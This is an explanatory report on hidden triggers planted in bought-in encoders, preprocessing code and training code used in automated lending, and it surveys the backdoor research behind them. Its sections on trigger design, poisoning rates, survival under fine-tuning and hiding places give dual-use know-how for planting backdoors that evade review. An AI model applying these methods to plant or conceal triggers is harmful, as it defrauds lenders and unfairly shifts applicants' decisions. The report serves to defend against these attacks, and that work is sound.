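# Hidden triggers in third-party feature components of automated lending decisions

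## Feature components and hidden triggers in a lending decision

Automated lending uses software to approve, price or decline loan applications with little or no human review. The software is usually a chain of parts, most of which turn the application into numbers for a model at the end. A *feature component* is any part that produces those numbers, either a machine-learning model or ordinary code. The *downstream model* is the lender's own model, which uses the numbers to produce a score or a decision. Lenders write some feature components themselves and buy or download others.

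A third-party component can contain a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that someone planted deliberately. The backdoor stays inactive on ordinary applications but changes the result when an application contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. The US standards agency NIST (2025) covers this under "supply chain model poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and considers designing models that withstand it a critical open problem.

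### One application, step by step

Suppose an applicant asks to borrow $12,000 over three years. She enters her income, address, type of employment and time in her job, uploads a payslip, and lets the lender read a year of transactions from her bank account. A statistical model cannot use any of this information in its raw form.

For the typed fields, preprocessing code replaces each category with numbers ("self-employed" may become a 1 in one column and a 0 in several others), fills gaps with a median or a fixed default, and rescales amounts so that an income in the tens of thousands does not outweigh a job tenure in single digits. A document reader extracts the employer's name and the net pay from the payslip image.

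The bank transactions are harder to turn into features, because much of their content is free-text descriptions. *Open Banking Foundational Model* (2025) points out that these fit poorly into numerical or categorical features. The older solution was to design summaries by hand, such as a rolling average balance or the number of days since the last cash advance. The newer one is an encoder, a neural network that converts the whole sequence of transactions into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding.

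An encoder still needs a good deal of ordinary code around it. *Transaction Foundation Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Financial Transaction Data* (2026) applies a ready-made NVIDIA encoder to money-laundering records, whose fields differ from those of the card payments it was trained on. To make the records fit, the researchers sorted amounts into buckets, put a hash of the other party's account number where the encoder expected a merchant, and used fixed defaults for missing fields. Loan data would need similar code, and a hidden rule could be in that code as easily as in the network.

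The downstream model then scores the applicant, and a cutoff turns the score into a decision. In the loan scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicts a risk score, and the bank grants credit if the score is below 0.5. At some lenders, nobody reviews the decision before it takes effect. For example, the fintech platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) fully automated both approval and pricing.

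Write $x$ for the application, $\varphi$ for the feature component, $g$ for the downstream model and $t$ for the cutoff. Then

$$s(x) = g(\varphi(x)), \qquad D(x) = \begin{cases}\text{approve} & \text{if } s(x) < t\\ \text{decline} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model $g$ can be very simple. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that the fintech company Revolut built for its own use, and reports strong results on tasks such as credit scoring with a linear model on top of the embeddings, $g(z) = w \cdot z + b$ with $z = \varphi(x)$.

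The downstream model $g$ receives only $\varphi(x)$, not $x$, so two applicants with the same $\varphi(x)$ get the same decision, however different their applications were. A component that gives a weak application the feature values of a strong one therefore gets it the strong one's decision, even though $g$ works exactly as designed. In practice, a lender often feeds $g$ from several components plus some raw fields, and each component's influence on the score depends on how heavily $g$ relies on it.

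### Which parts come from outside

Revolut is unusual in having enough data to train an encoder from scratch. In *Banks Are Building Private Models, But The Model Is Not The Moat*, Forrester says only a small number of institutions can do this and expects most to gain more from adapting existing models. The Brazilian bank Nubank also built its own model, while the credit-scoring company FICO offers a transaction model as a vendor.

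A lender can depend on a supplier's encoder without receiving its output directly. Plaid, a US company that connects financial apps to customers' bank accounts, provides an example. In *Building a transaction foundation model to power intelligent finance*, Plaid managers Chetlapalli and Yao (2026) describe an encoder for single transactions that the company now uses to detect income, loan payments and bank fees. A lender that buys the income figure is therefore using the encoder, even if it never receives an embedding. A second model, which processes whole sequences of transactions, was being tested for underwriting in June 2026. That month, *Learning the grammar of money with a sequential foundation model* (Chetlapalli and Yao, 2026) reported that, by the company's own figures, the model lowered default risk by 13.6% at a 70% approval rate.

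The output can be even more compressed. Plaid's LendScore, introduced in October 2025, gives the lender a number from 1 to 99, with reason codes for declined applicants, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Introduces Credit Risk Score Based on Real-Time Cash Flow Data*. Tearsheet reports that the two Plaid encoders can feed into the score. A bought score like this is a feature component if the lender's own model takes it as an input. The same applies to identity and fraud risk scores, which may draw on the applicant's device or past behaviour. Sacra, for example, describes Plaid's Trust Index 2 as a fraud model that uses behavioural signals.

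Even a component built in-house may contain other people's work. NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models* advertises example code that any institution can use to start building transaction embeddings, and names four consultancies that will help. The transaction model in *Enhancing Foundation Models in Transaction Understanding with LLM-based Sentence Embeddings* (2026) takes its initial embeddings from openly published Llama and Mistral language models. A lender that bought such a component would depend on the language model's publisher without having a contract with it.

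It is hard to say how common outside supply is in lending specifically. The nearest figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that covers AI of every kind. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026 and 53% of those with high materiality, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In the previous round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the third-party share at a third, up from 17% in 2022. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe the participants rather than the sector. Lewis Silkin's figures on how firms understand their systems are more useful to anyone vetting a component. For systems they had developed themselves, 77% of firms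 relied on deep technical understanding. For third-party systems, 24% did so, and most relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

### The bank and the dishonest supplier

The standard example of what could go wrong comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), in which a hypothetical bank outsources the training of a loan classifier to a supplier called Snoogle. The classifier approves or declines a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount. Like any careful buyer, the bank tests the delivered classifier on applications it had held back, and finds that it is as accurate as promised.

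Snoogle, however, has built in a way to change any applicant's result by changing the application very slightly. It then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which details to alter, for instance the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's classifier approves the loan. The altered application is still plausible, and the bank's accuracy test does not detect the backdoor, because applications with exactly those details almost never occur in the held-back sample. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors of this kind cannot be detected by any efficient test.

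The *backdoor key* is the secret information that lets Snoogle turn an ordinary application into an approved one. In some designs, the key is a fixed change that works on every application, so anyone who sees an application before and after the change can copy it. In others, the change depends on the rest of the application, so seeing such examples does not help an outsider.

Snoogle supplied the entire classifier. The supplier of a feature component controls less, because the lender later trains $g$ on its own records. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) studied this weaker position with image encoders. The attacker has no access to the customer's training data or training process, but still aims to control the final classification.

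### Two conditions and two measures

Let $\tilde\varphi$ be a backdoored component and $\varphi$ an honest one for the same job. The lender fits its downstream model to whichever component it received, so the two systems also differ in $g$; call their decisions $\tilde D$ and $D$. Let $T_k(x)$ be the application $x$ after someone with the backdoor key $k$ has put the trigger in, and let $y^*$ be the result the attacker wants. The component has a backdoor if

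1. $\tilde D(x) = D(x)$ for nearly all applications that arise in normal business, and
2. $\tilde D(T_k(x)) = y^*$ for all or most of the applications the attacker cares about.

Jia and colleagues call these the utility goal and the effectiveness goal. Their utility goal is looser than condition 1 because it requires the two systems to be equally accurate but allows them to disagree about individuals. The looser version is often the realistic one, because even untampered components from different suppliers will disagree about some applicants. A lender that compares two components therefore cannot treat every disagreement as a sign of tampering.

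Goldwasser and colleagues add a third requirement, that the triggered application stay close to the original, with $\lVert x - T_k(x)\rVert \le \gamma$ for some small $\gamma$. Without this requirement, the definition would cover an applicant who doubles her stated income, which would also win approval from a system with no hidden trigger. They also give a version for models that output a number, where the trigger must bring the output within a margin $\beta$ of the attacker's target. That version fits credit scores and risk-based pricing, where an attacker may want a cheaper loan rather than just approval.

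Each condition has its measure. For $n$ triggered applications, the *attack success rate* is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\tilde D(T_k(x_i)) = y^*\right],$$

the share that receive the attacker's chosen result. For $m$ applications without the trigger, with $y_j$ the decision that later proved right, the *clean accuracy* is

$$\text{CA} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\tilde D(x_j) = y_j\right].$$

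Some papers use these terms differently. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022), for example, uses "clean accuracy" only for the model without a backdoor and "test accuracy" for the backdoored model.

The attack success rate can mislead in lending because many applicants would have been approved anyway. Suppose a clean system, one without the backdoor, would approve 700 of 1,000 triggered applications and the backdoored system approves 970. The attack success rate is 97%, but the backdoor can have turned at most 300 declines into approvals. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* handles this by reporting a baseline, the success rate of the same triggered inputs against a clean model, which in the example is 70%. A stricter measure counts only applicants whom the clean system declines. If the backdoored system also approves everyone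 the clean system approves, the figure is 270 out of 300, or 90%.

Clean accuracy has a different weakness, because a lender learns who repays only for the loans it made. The data behind *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* includes the repayment outcome $y_j$ only for funded loans. Defaults are also rare enough in many portfolios that a model that approved everybody would look accurate. Credit modellers therefore tend to use the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that transaction embeddings improved AUC by 1.25% at Nubank, about three times the gain from a typical model launch there. A lender choosing a component will look at figures like this, which a backdoored component can match.

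### Who could plant a trigger

In Snoogle's case, the supplier itself plants the trigger. It controls the whole component, can test the trigger at leisure, and can sell approvals. It also has the most to lose, since anyone who buys an approval could expose it.

An **insider** at the supplier or the lender puts less of other people's money at risk and may need very little access. NIST lists control of source code as a separate capability, which includes control of the random number generator and third-party libraries. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one construction that requires tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so the training data and algorithm can be exactly what the customer specified. An insider might want loans for accomplices, or, if they have a grievance, might prefer a trigger that causes good applicants to be declined.

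An **upstream publisher** releases a model or library that a supplier later builds into its component. Jia and colleagues describe a variant in which a third party takes someone else's clean encoder, adds a backdoor and republishes it for download. This attacker may not know which lenders will use the component, so they have reason to target a common task and wait for users, or to sell the key to someone better placed to use it.

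Anyone who **compromises an update** can bypass the lender's original vetting. Improvements to Plaid's sequence model reach customers automatically through their existing integration, which Chetlapalli and Yao present as an advantage, and it is one when the update is legitimate. But according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group discussed how firms may have limited control over vendors' changes, which often come at short notice. An outside criminal who gained access to the update process would most likely want money quickly, through loans that nobody intends to repay.

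The real poisoning cases that NIST describes involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no lender. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders could send them. NIST also considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs control over training. That difficulty protects a lender much less against a supplier than against outsiders, because the supplier controls training from the start.

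### Bugs, adversarial examples and proxy variables

A **bug** can produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it. For example, preprocessing code might fill a blank "months at current address" with 999, which the downstream model would treat as 83 years of stability, so anyone who left the field blank would benefit. Ordinary monitoring would catch this error because blank fields are common, but it might miss a rarer one. Testing inputs and outputs cannot show whether a programmer made a mistake or planted the behaviour for customers. Evidence of intent comes from the history of the code and the people who changed it.

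An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered slightly to exploit a weakness the model acquired by accident in normal training. Anybody who finds the weakness can use it. A backdoor must be planted before the component goes into service, then activated in an application by someone who has the key or a trigger they can copy. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a backdoor can exist in a model whose training method would otherwise leave no adversarial examples, and that it can work with much smaller changes. With $d$ input values, natural adversarial examples need changes of the order of $\sqrt d$, while their backdoor needs changes of the order of $d^{\varepsilon}$ for a small $\varepsilon$. For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/4$, that is 100 against 10, ignoring constants. The difference matters more for a long transaction history than for a form with twenty fields.

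A **discriminatory proxy variable** is an input, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. It shifts decisions for a whole group every day, without any secret or any action by the applicant, so comparing groups across many applications can reveal it. The same comparison is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor. In one dataset of 125,345 applications in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, twenty triggered approvals would change the overall approval rate by less than 0.02 percentage points.

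## How a trigger in a component reaches the decision

A lender can keep full control of its downstream model, train it on its own loan records with correct outcomes, and still end up with a backdoored system. The downstream model learns which regions of feature space (the set of all values the component can output) contain borrowers who repaid, and it approves new applicants whose features fall there. A backdoored component maps applications that contain the trigger into one of these regions.

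### A worked example

Take a component that outputs two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a downstream model that is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The score here is the estimated probability of repayment, so the lender approves at 0.5 or above. (The risk score in the previous section ran the other way, with low scores approved.) Training on the lender's own records has produced weights of 3 and 2 and an intercept of −1:

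$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = 3z_1 + 2z_2 - 1.$$

The component gives an applicant with weak finances the features (0.2, −0.1), so $u = 0.6 - 0.2 - 1 = -0.6$, the score is 0.35, and the lender declines. When the same applicant applies again with the trigger in place, the component outputs (0.9, 0.4), so $u = 2.7 + 0.8 - 1 = 2.5$, the score is 0.92, and the lender approves. The lender's weights are the same in both cases. An auditor who examined them would find nothing wrong, because an honest applicant with features (0.9, 0.4) should score 0.92.

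The supplier does not need to know the lender's weights. Suppose a second lender buys the same component and fits a model to its own records, with weights of 1 and 4 and an intercept of −1.2. This model scores the ordinary application 0.20 and the triggered one 0.79, so the second lender also approves the triggered application. If the component maps strong applicants to (0.9, 0.4), any accurate downstream model must approve most applications with those values.

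In the notation of the previous section, let $x_+$ be a strong application that the attacker uses as a model. Jia and colleagues call this the reference input. The backdoored component $\tilde\varphi$ then has two properties:

$$\tilde\varphi(x) \approx \varphi(x) \ \text{ for ordinary } x, \qquad \tilde\varphi(T_k(x)) \approx \tilde\varphi(x_+).$$

Because of the first property, the lender's training goes much as it would with an honest component, and the model remains accurate. Because of the second, the downstream model gives a triggered application roughly the score of $x_+$, provided that its score changes smoothly with the features. (A model built from decision trees splits at thresholds, so it can give different scores to applications with nearly the same features.) Honest training does not correct the error because the lender's records contain no triggered applications to learn from.

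The attack depends on the downstream model classifying $x_+$ as the attacker intends. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks as the reference input. The attack success rate was 99.73% with the first, but only 11.64% and 0.23% with the other two, which the downstream classifier did not recognise as trucks. This dependence gives a lender little protection, because an encoder built around all three photographs reached a success rate of 99.24%, and it is not hard to guess what an excellent loan application looks like.

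### Encoder backdoors since 2018

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, described the system as a classifier $g$ applied to the output of a bought-in feature extractor. They tampered with extractors for skin-cancer screening, speech recognition, face verification and autonomous steering. Their trigger was a single chosen input, such as one patient's skin image, together with slightly noisy versions of it. The lending equivalent would be a component that favours one applicant's file. They report that more than 96% of the chosen inputs produced the result the attacker wanted, while accuracy on other inputs differed from that of a clean system by less than 0.6%. Changing the classifier gave limited protection. With three alternative classifier designs in the skin-cancer system, the attack still succeeded between 80% and 99% of the time.

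A trigger that works for anybody is more useful to someone who wants to sell approvals. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, built one from a small pattern added to an image. They called it a latent backdoor because its target is a category that the published model does not yet have. For example, they planted a backdoor aimed at American stop signs in a model trained on German traffic signs. The backdoor became usable when a customer adapted the model to American signs, and the model then classified every triggered image as a stop sign. A transaction encoder similarly has no "approve" output that a lender could test before building its own model on top.

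The latent backdoor sometimes noticeably reduced accuracy. Face-recognition systems built on the tampered model were 91.4% to 94.0% accurate, compared with 97.4% to 97.7% for those built on a clean one. A buyer with a clean model for comparison could have noticed the gap, but couldn't have told from it whether the cause was a backdoor or poor training.

Two years later, an attack by Jia and colleagues mostly avoided that loss of accuracy. Across six combinations of training data and task, the attack succeeded 95.0% to 99.7% of the time, while the same triggers produced the target result in clean systems 1.7% to 46.1% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images usually stayed within one percentage point of the clean system's. The exception was reading house numbers, where accuracy rose from 58.5% to about 69%. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the features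 for that noisy dataset. On that task, a buyer who compared the two encoders on accuracy alone would have chosen the backdoored one. A single encoder could also support attacks on three different tasks at once, with success rates of 93% to 100%, and the detectors that Jia and colleagues tried did not reliably find the backdoor.

These experiments used images or sound. An attacker who can alter a patch of pixels has more freedom than one who must fill in a plausible loan form, so experiments on tabular data give a better idea of the risk for typed fields.

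### Where the backdoor can be, and what a reviewer sees

In the encoder studies, the backdoor was in the learned weights, which are stored as a large file of numbers. A lender can confirm that the component's standard architecture matches the documentation, but a person cannot interpret an individual weight. Ji and colleagues kept the original architecture because a buyer could easily detect a change by checking the model's specification.

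Clean training data does not prove that the delivered weights are clean, because a backdoor can be added after training. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of finished models directly, with no further training. Their backdoors achieved success rates of at least 96% on four image tasks and reduced accuracy by less than 3%. A lender that inspects a supplier's training data therefore also needs evidence that the data and the agreed training procedure produced the delivered file. Hong and colleagues suggest that suppliers attach a cryptographic proof of this. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed random features with a hidden structure that is even harder for a reviewer to detect.

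**Preprocessing code and lookup tables** are easier to examine, provided the supplier hands over the source. A backdoor here could be a condition that tests for an exact loan amount together with a particular job title, or a table row that gives an unknown employer the highest stability rating. It would look like ordinary business logic among what may be hundreds of legitimate rules and constants. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, describe a hospital pipeline that fills a missing diastolic blood pressure with the patient's previous reading or, failing that, with 59.0. A reader of the code cannot tell whether 59.0 is right, but someone with the data can recompute it. A lender can likewise ask where each constant came from and recalculate those that supposedly summarise data. A condition that nobody can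 explain in business terms is suspicious even if no application has ever met it. If the supplier runs the code on its own servers and returns only features, the lender cannot make these checks.

Joe and colleagues mainly studied a different place for the trigger, the pattern of missing values. Their models predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 17 measurements over 48 hours. Each patient's table therefore has 816 cells, and on average 57% are empty because staff do not measure everything every hour. Many models for such data also receive a second table, called a mask, that marks which cells were measured and which the pipeline filled in. The trigger was a particular arrangement of empty cells. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, it succeeded 98% of the time against the simplest of four models. An earlier attack that altered the measurements themselves needed a 3%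 poisoning rate to match it. The usual measure of performance on ordinary patients, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell by only about 0.01.

Loan data also has gaps, such as optional fields, months without transactions and accounts the applicant did not connect. A reviewer looking at a triggered application would see believable values in every completed field. If the lender logs only the features after gap-filling, the logs don't contain the trigger, because a filled-in median looks the same as a real value. The lender would have to store the raw application or the mask to see the pattern.

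The 98% may not carry over to lending. Joe and colleagues poisoned the training records of the final model, which a component supplier normally cannot do to a lender. A supplier would have to put the rule into its own encoder or code, which Joe and colleagues did not test. They also expect the attack to work less well on models that ignore the mask. A form with 20 optional fields allows about a million patterns of blanks, far fewer than the $2^{816}$ in the hospital data, so a lender could list the patterns that have occurred and look at the rare ones. Joe and colleagues base their claim that manual inspectors would be very unlikely to notice the trigger on a numerical similarity score, and did not ask any inspectors.

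An **extra path in the architecture** is a set of connections that carries the trigger's effect to the output separately from the layers that do the normal work. *Architectural Backdoors*, a guide from Palo Alto Networks, which sells model scanning, describes the typical form as a parallel path from the model's input to its output. It recommends viewing the network as a diagram in a tool such as Netron, which is free. The path would appear as a branch that leaves near the input, bypasses the main layers and rejoins near the output. Many legitimate networks also have connections that skip layers, so a branch alone does not prove that there is a backdoor. The supplier should be able to explain the purpose of each one, and if the architecture is a standard one, its published description shows which ones belong there. A lender that can reach the component only through an online interface cannot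 do this check, because it requires access to the architecture.

The last place a trigger can be hidden is **training code**, if a supplier provides the software for training or adapting an encoder on the lender's records. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed only the code that computes this number. Their attacker never touched the training data or saw the finished model. A lender using such code would produce the backdoored model itself, but would find clean records, a standard architecture and normal settings.

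Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov think a reviewer can find this kind of tampering by reading the code. Warning signs include a loss function that creates its own inputs, changes labels or runs the model more often than the documentation explains. They examined three popular open-source libraries and found that the automated tests were little help, because they checked the shape of the loss but not its value. If the supplier trains the model and delivers only the weights, the lender never sees the altered code and again has only the weights to examine.

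### Which part of a system can carry a backdoor alone

A decision system has several parts, and a clean part might block a backdoor in another. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tested this on a system that answers questions about speech recordings. An encoder turns the audio into embeddings, a small network called a connector converts these into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. The trigger was the click of a typewriter key. One attack was meant to replace the transcript with a fixed sentence, and another to make the system label the speaker's emotion as "angry".

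The researchers trained some parts on poisoned recordings and froze others in a clean state, keeping their weights fixed. In the last three tests, they took one part from the fully poisoned system, froze it, and trained the other two on clean recordings.

| Encoder | Connector | Language model | Success, transcript | Success, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | Poisoned training | Poisoned training | 99.2% | 93.7% |
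| Frozen, clean | Poisoned training | Poisoned training | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Poisoned training | Frozen, clean | Poisoned training | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Poisoned training | Poisoned training | Frozen, clean | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Poisoned training | Frozen, clean | Frozen, clean | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Frozen, clean | Poisoned training | Frozen, clean | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Frozen, clean | Frozen, clean | Poisoned training | 0.0% | 57.1% |
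| Reused, poisoned | Clean training | Clean training | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Clean training | Reused, poisoned | Clean training | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Clean training | Clean training | Reused, poisoned | 0.0% | 17.2% |

Keeping one part clean lowered the success rate only slightly, by at most 9.7 percentage points. When only one part was trained on poisoned data, both backdoors worked at close to full strength only if that part was the encoder. Fortier and colleagues expected this because the later parts get all their information about the recording from the encoder.

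The test closest to a lender's position is the one that reused a poisoned encoder and trained everything after it on clean data. There the transcript backdoor disappeared completely, as did two others that targeted the speaker's age and gender. The emotion backdoor survived at 63.5%. (The 19.1% and 17.2% in the final rows are close to the one in six that guessing among six emotions would give.)

Fortier and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the embeddings of each recording with and without the click. In the poisoned encoder's output, the click changed the embedding most in the transcript attack, where the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means they point in the same direction). After a connector trained on clean data processed them, the two versions were almost identical for transcript, age and gender, but their similarity was only 0.93 for emotion. So a large change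 in the features did not guarantee that the backdoor would still work, and training the later parts on clean data sometimes cancelled the change.

They hypothesize that clean training overrides a backdoor when the attacker's answer plainly contradicts the recording. Emotion is more ambiguous, so "angry" remains a plausible answer for many voices. If this is right, credit scoring is more like emotion recognition than transcription, because one of two applicants with nearly identical files may repay while the other defaults. However, they did not test credit data.

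The 63.5% is also weak evidence of what a determined supplier could achieve, because the encoder came from an attack on the whole system and nobody had designed it to work with parts trained elsewhere. Jia and colleagues designed an encoder for that purpose, and it passed its backdoor on to honestly trained classifiers more than 95% of the time.

### What retraining removes

The effect of retraining depends on which part the lender retrains and where the backdoor is. The table covers three options. The entries for preprocessing code follow from the fact that training changes weights but not this code.

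| Location of the backdoor | Train only the downstream model | Fine-tune the component | Reset the component's weights and train from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Usually remains if designed for reuse | Sometimes removed | Removed |
| Preprocessing code or tables | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Extra path in the architecture | Remains | Can remain | Can remain |
| Training code | Remains in weights already delivered | May return if the lender uses the same code | May return if the lender uses the same code |

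Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new data, and the results for encoder weights conflict. Yao and colleagues placed a backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers in a face-recognition model. The attack's success rate fell to 0% when the customer fine-tuned any layer before the 14th, but the backdoor survived when the customer trained only the last layer, which was the usual advice at the time. A lender does not know which layer to start from, so the safe choice is to fine-tune all of them, but that takes more data than many customers have. In the experiment, accuracy fell as the customer fine-tuned more layers on the same amount of data, and this loss could be serious for a lender with few recorded defaults.

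The attack by Ji and colleagues was harder to remove. After 500 rounds of tuning the entire skin-cancer system, about 96% of the chosen inputs still received the attacker's result, and further tuning made no difference. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning the whole model for a substantially different task often reduced the success rates of several earlier encoder backdoors to between 1% and 3%. Their own backdoor had a success rate of up to 97% under full fine-tuning. A lender can reasonably expect full fine-tuning to remove some older kinds of backdoor, but cannot treat it as proof that none is left.

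Retraining from random weights is more thorough. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared three backdoored image models, two with the backdoor in the weights and one with it in the architecture. At first, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in all three. The researchers then reset the weights and trained each model to recognise faces. The trigger now had no more effect on the two models whose weights had been backdoored than on a model that had never had a backdoor. In the model with the architectural backdoor, it cut accuracy by a factor of eight, to the level of chance, and the model labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. In a lending system, such a failure would lead to approval only if the output happened to fall on the approval side of the cutoff.

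A later experiment shows that control can also survive retraining. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), one architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after its testers reset all the weights and retrained on clean images. The success rate of a backdoor in the weights fell below 2% under the same treatment. Resetting an encoder also discards the pre-training that the lender paid for, so it is realistic only for institutions with enough data to build their own.

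Some backdoors published in 2026, including those described by Jin and colleagues and in *BadBone* (2026), become active only after the user adapts the component, so a lender has to repeat its tests on the adapted version. The evidence for these backdoors comes from the laboratory. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that security researchers have no record of the BadBone attack in a deployed system.

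## How easily credit and other tabular models are backdoored

The typed part of a loan application is tabular data, with a row for each applicant and a column for each field. Since 2020, several studies have planted triggers in tabular models by altering at most a few percent of the training records, and the triggers often worked nearly every time. But the results vary. In tests by researchers at a German insurer, the same method worked easily on one dataset and mostly failed on another.

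### How an application differs from a photograph

The fields of a loan application have different types and limits, whereas the pixels in a photograph are all the same kind of number. Income can take thousands of values, the number of dependants only a few, and employment type has to come from a list. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* that an inconspicuous trigger has to fit the distribution of each field separately.

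Categories are restrictive in another way. Preprocessing often gives each category its own column, a method called one-hot encoding. With columns for salaried, self-employed, retired and unemployed, every applicant has a 1 in exactly one of them:

$$c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 = 1, \qquad c_l \in \{0, 1\}.$$

A record with two 1s in the same one-hot field describes an impossible applicant, and a one-line check will find it. There is also no value between "salaried" and "retired", so an attacker cannot change the field slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel.

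Tables have no spatial structure, so a lender could shuffle the columns of one without changing its meaning. A trigger in a table is therefore a set of values in particular fields, whereas a trigger in a photograph can be a group of neighbouring pixels, such as a sticker in the corner.

A single field can also dominate a model that has no backdoor. Pleiter and colleagues found that in one clean model, one value of the field "sub_grade", apparently a credit grade, moved more than 90% of predictions to the same class. A large change in score after a small change in the input is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor in a credit model.

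An *out-of-range trigger* gives a field a value that no genuine record has. Pleiter and colleagues set the value above the field's maximum by 10% of its range, which would be 64.8 months for a loan term that runs from 12 to 60 months. A model learns such a value easily because every record that contains it has the attacker's label. But an application form with a fixed list of terms would not accept the value, and a range check on the training data would find it.

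An *in-range trigger* combines values that are common individually but rarely or never occur together. For example, many applicants are retired and many are under 30, but almost none are both. Pleiter and colleagues used the most common value in each of three fields, after confirming that no clean record had all three. Each value passes its range check because only the combination is unusual. A dataset with 68 fields has 50,116 sets of three fields, too many for a reviewer to check by hand.

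### Experiments on loan records

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment on loan data using federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their records. Each malicious participant planted only part of the trigger, and the attacker used the complete trigger after training. On the loan data, the trigger set six fields to values above their normal maximum. A lender's range checks would reject such an application. The experiment is also more relevant to lenders that train a model jointly than to those that buy a component.

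Pleiter and colleagues published a broader study in 2023 and later revised it. Their Loan dataset has about 589,000 records, each with 60 numerical and 8 categorical fields. They tested three transformer-type neural networks, which learn how fields relate to each other (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), another neural network called DeepFM, and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

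Without a backdoor, these models were only 66% to 67% accurate on Loan, compared with 76% to 99% on the forestry, physics and astronomy datasets in the same study. The low accuracy did not make the trigger less reliable. A model that misclassified about a third of clean records could give the attacker's result on almost every triggered one, and the backdoor hardly changed its accuracy on clean records.

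When the trigger was an out-of-range value in a single numerical field, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough for the attack to succeed nearly 100% of the time in all but one case, whichever field contained the trigger. The in-range trigger also needed a rate of up to 3% and reached nearly 100% success in most settings. Results were less stable for the DeepFM model on the Loan dataset, where five runs of the in-range attack at a 3% poisoning rate succeeded 81%, 99%, 95%, 98% and 92% of the time. Pleiter and colleagues suspect that the software's default settings caused this variation. Because one run may not be typical, a lender that plants a backdoor to test its own defences should repeat the test several times.

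The choice of trigger field mattered only at low poisoning rates, where some fields needed at least twenty times as many altered records as others. Xie and colleagues found that fields with little influence on the prediction made better triggers on the Loan dataset. Pleiter and colleagues saw the same tendency in two of their models on Loan, but found no consistent rule across datasets. A reviewer therefore cannot safely limit a search to the most influential fields.

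In most of these tests, the attacker changed both the fields and the recorded outcome. Pleiter and colleagues also tried a *clean-label* attack, which adds the trigger only to records that already have the outcome the attacker wants and leaves that outcome unchanged. It needed about twice the poisoning rate on Loan. This attack is relevant to lending because a lender's repayment records are harder to falsify than a field on a form.

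In a training set of 589,000 loans, 3% is 17,670 records. An outsider would struggle to insert that many, but a supplier that trains on its own data would not. Some attacks need far fewer records. On the forestry data, 37 records with an out-of-range value were enough to backdoor TabNet.

### An encoding that turns categories into numbers

The triggers of Pleiter and colleagues changed numerical fields. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, found a way to include categories by replacing each one with a number based on how often it occurs. If a category occurs $c$ times and the most common one occurs $c_{\max}$ times, its number is

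$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}.$$

The most common category gets 0 and the rarest gets a value near or equal to 1. Suppose a dataset contains 500 salaried applicants, 300 self-employed, 150 retired and 50 seasonal workers. Their codes would be 0, 0.401, 0.701 and 0.902. (Small offsets separate categories that occur equally often.)

When every field is on a numerical scale, the attacker can calculate one set of shifts, add it to any record, and round the results to valid values. Because the starting values differ, two triggered applications may share no unusual value. An investigator searching for a repeated value, such as the same odd loan amount, could miss them.

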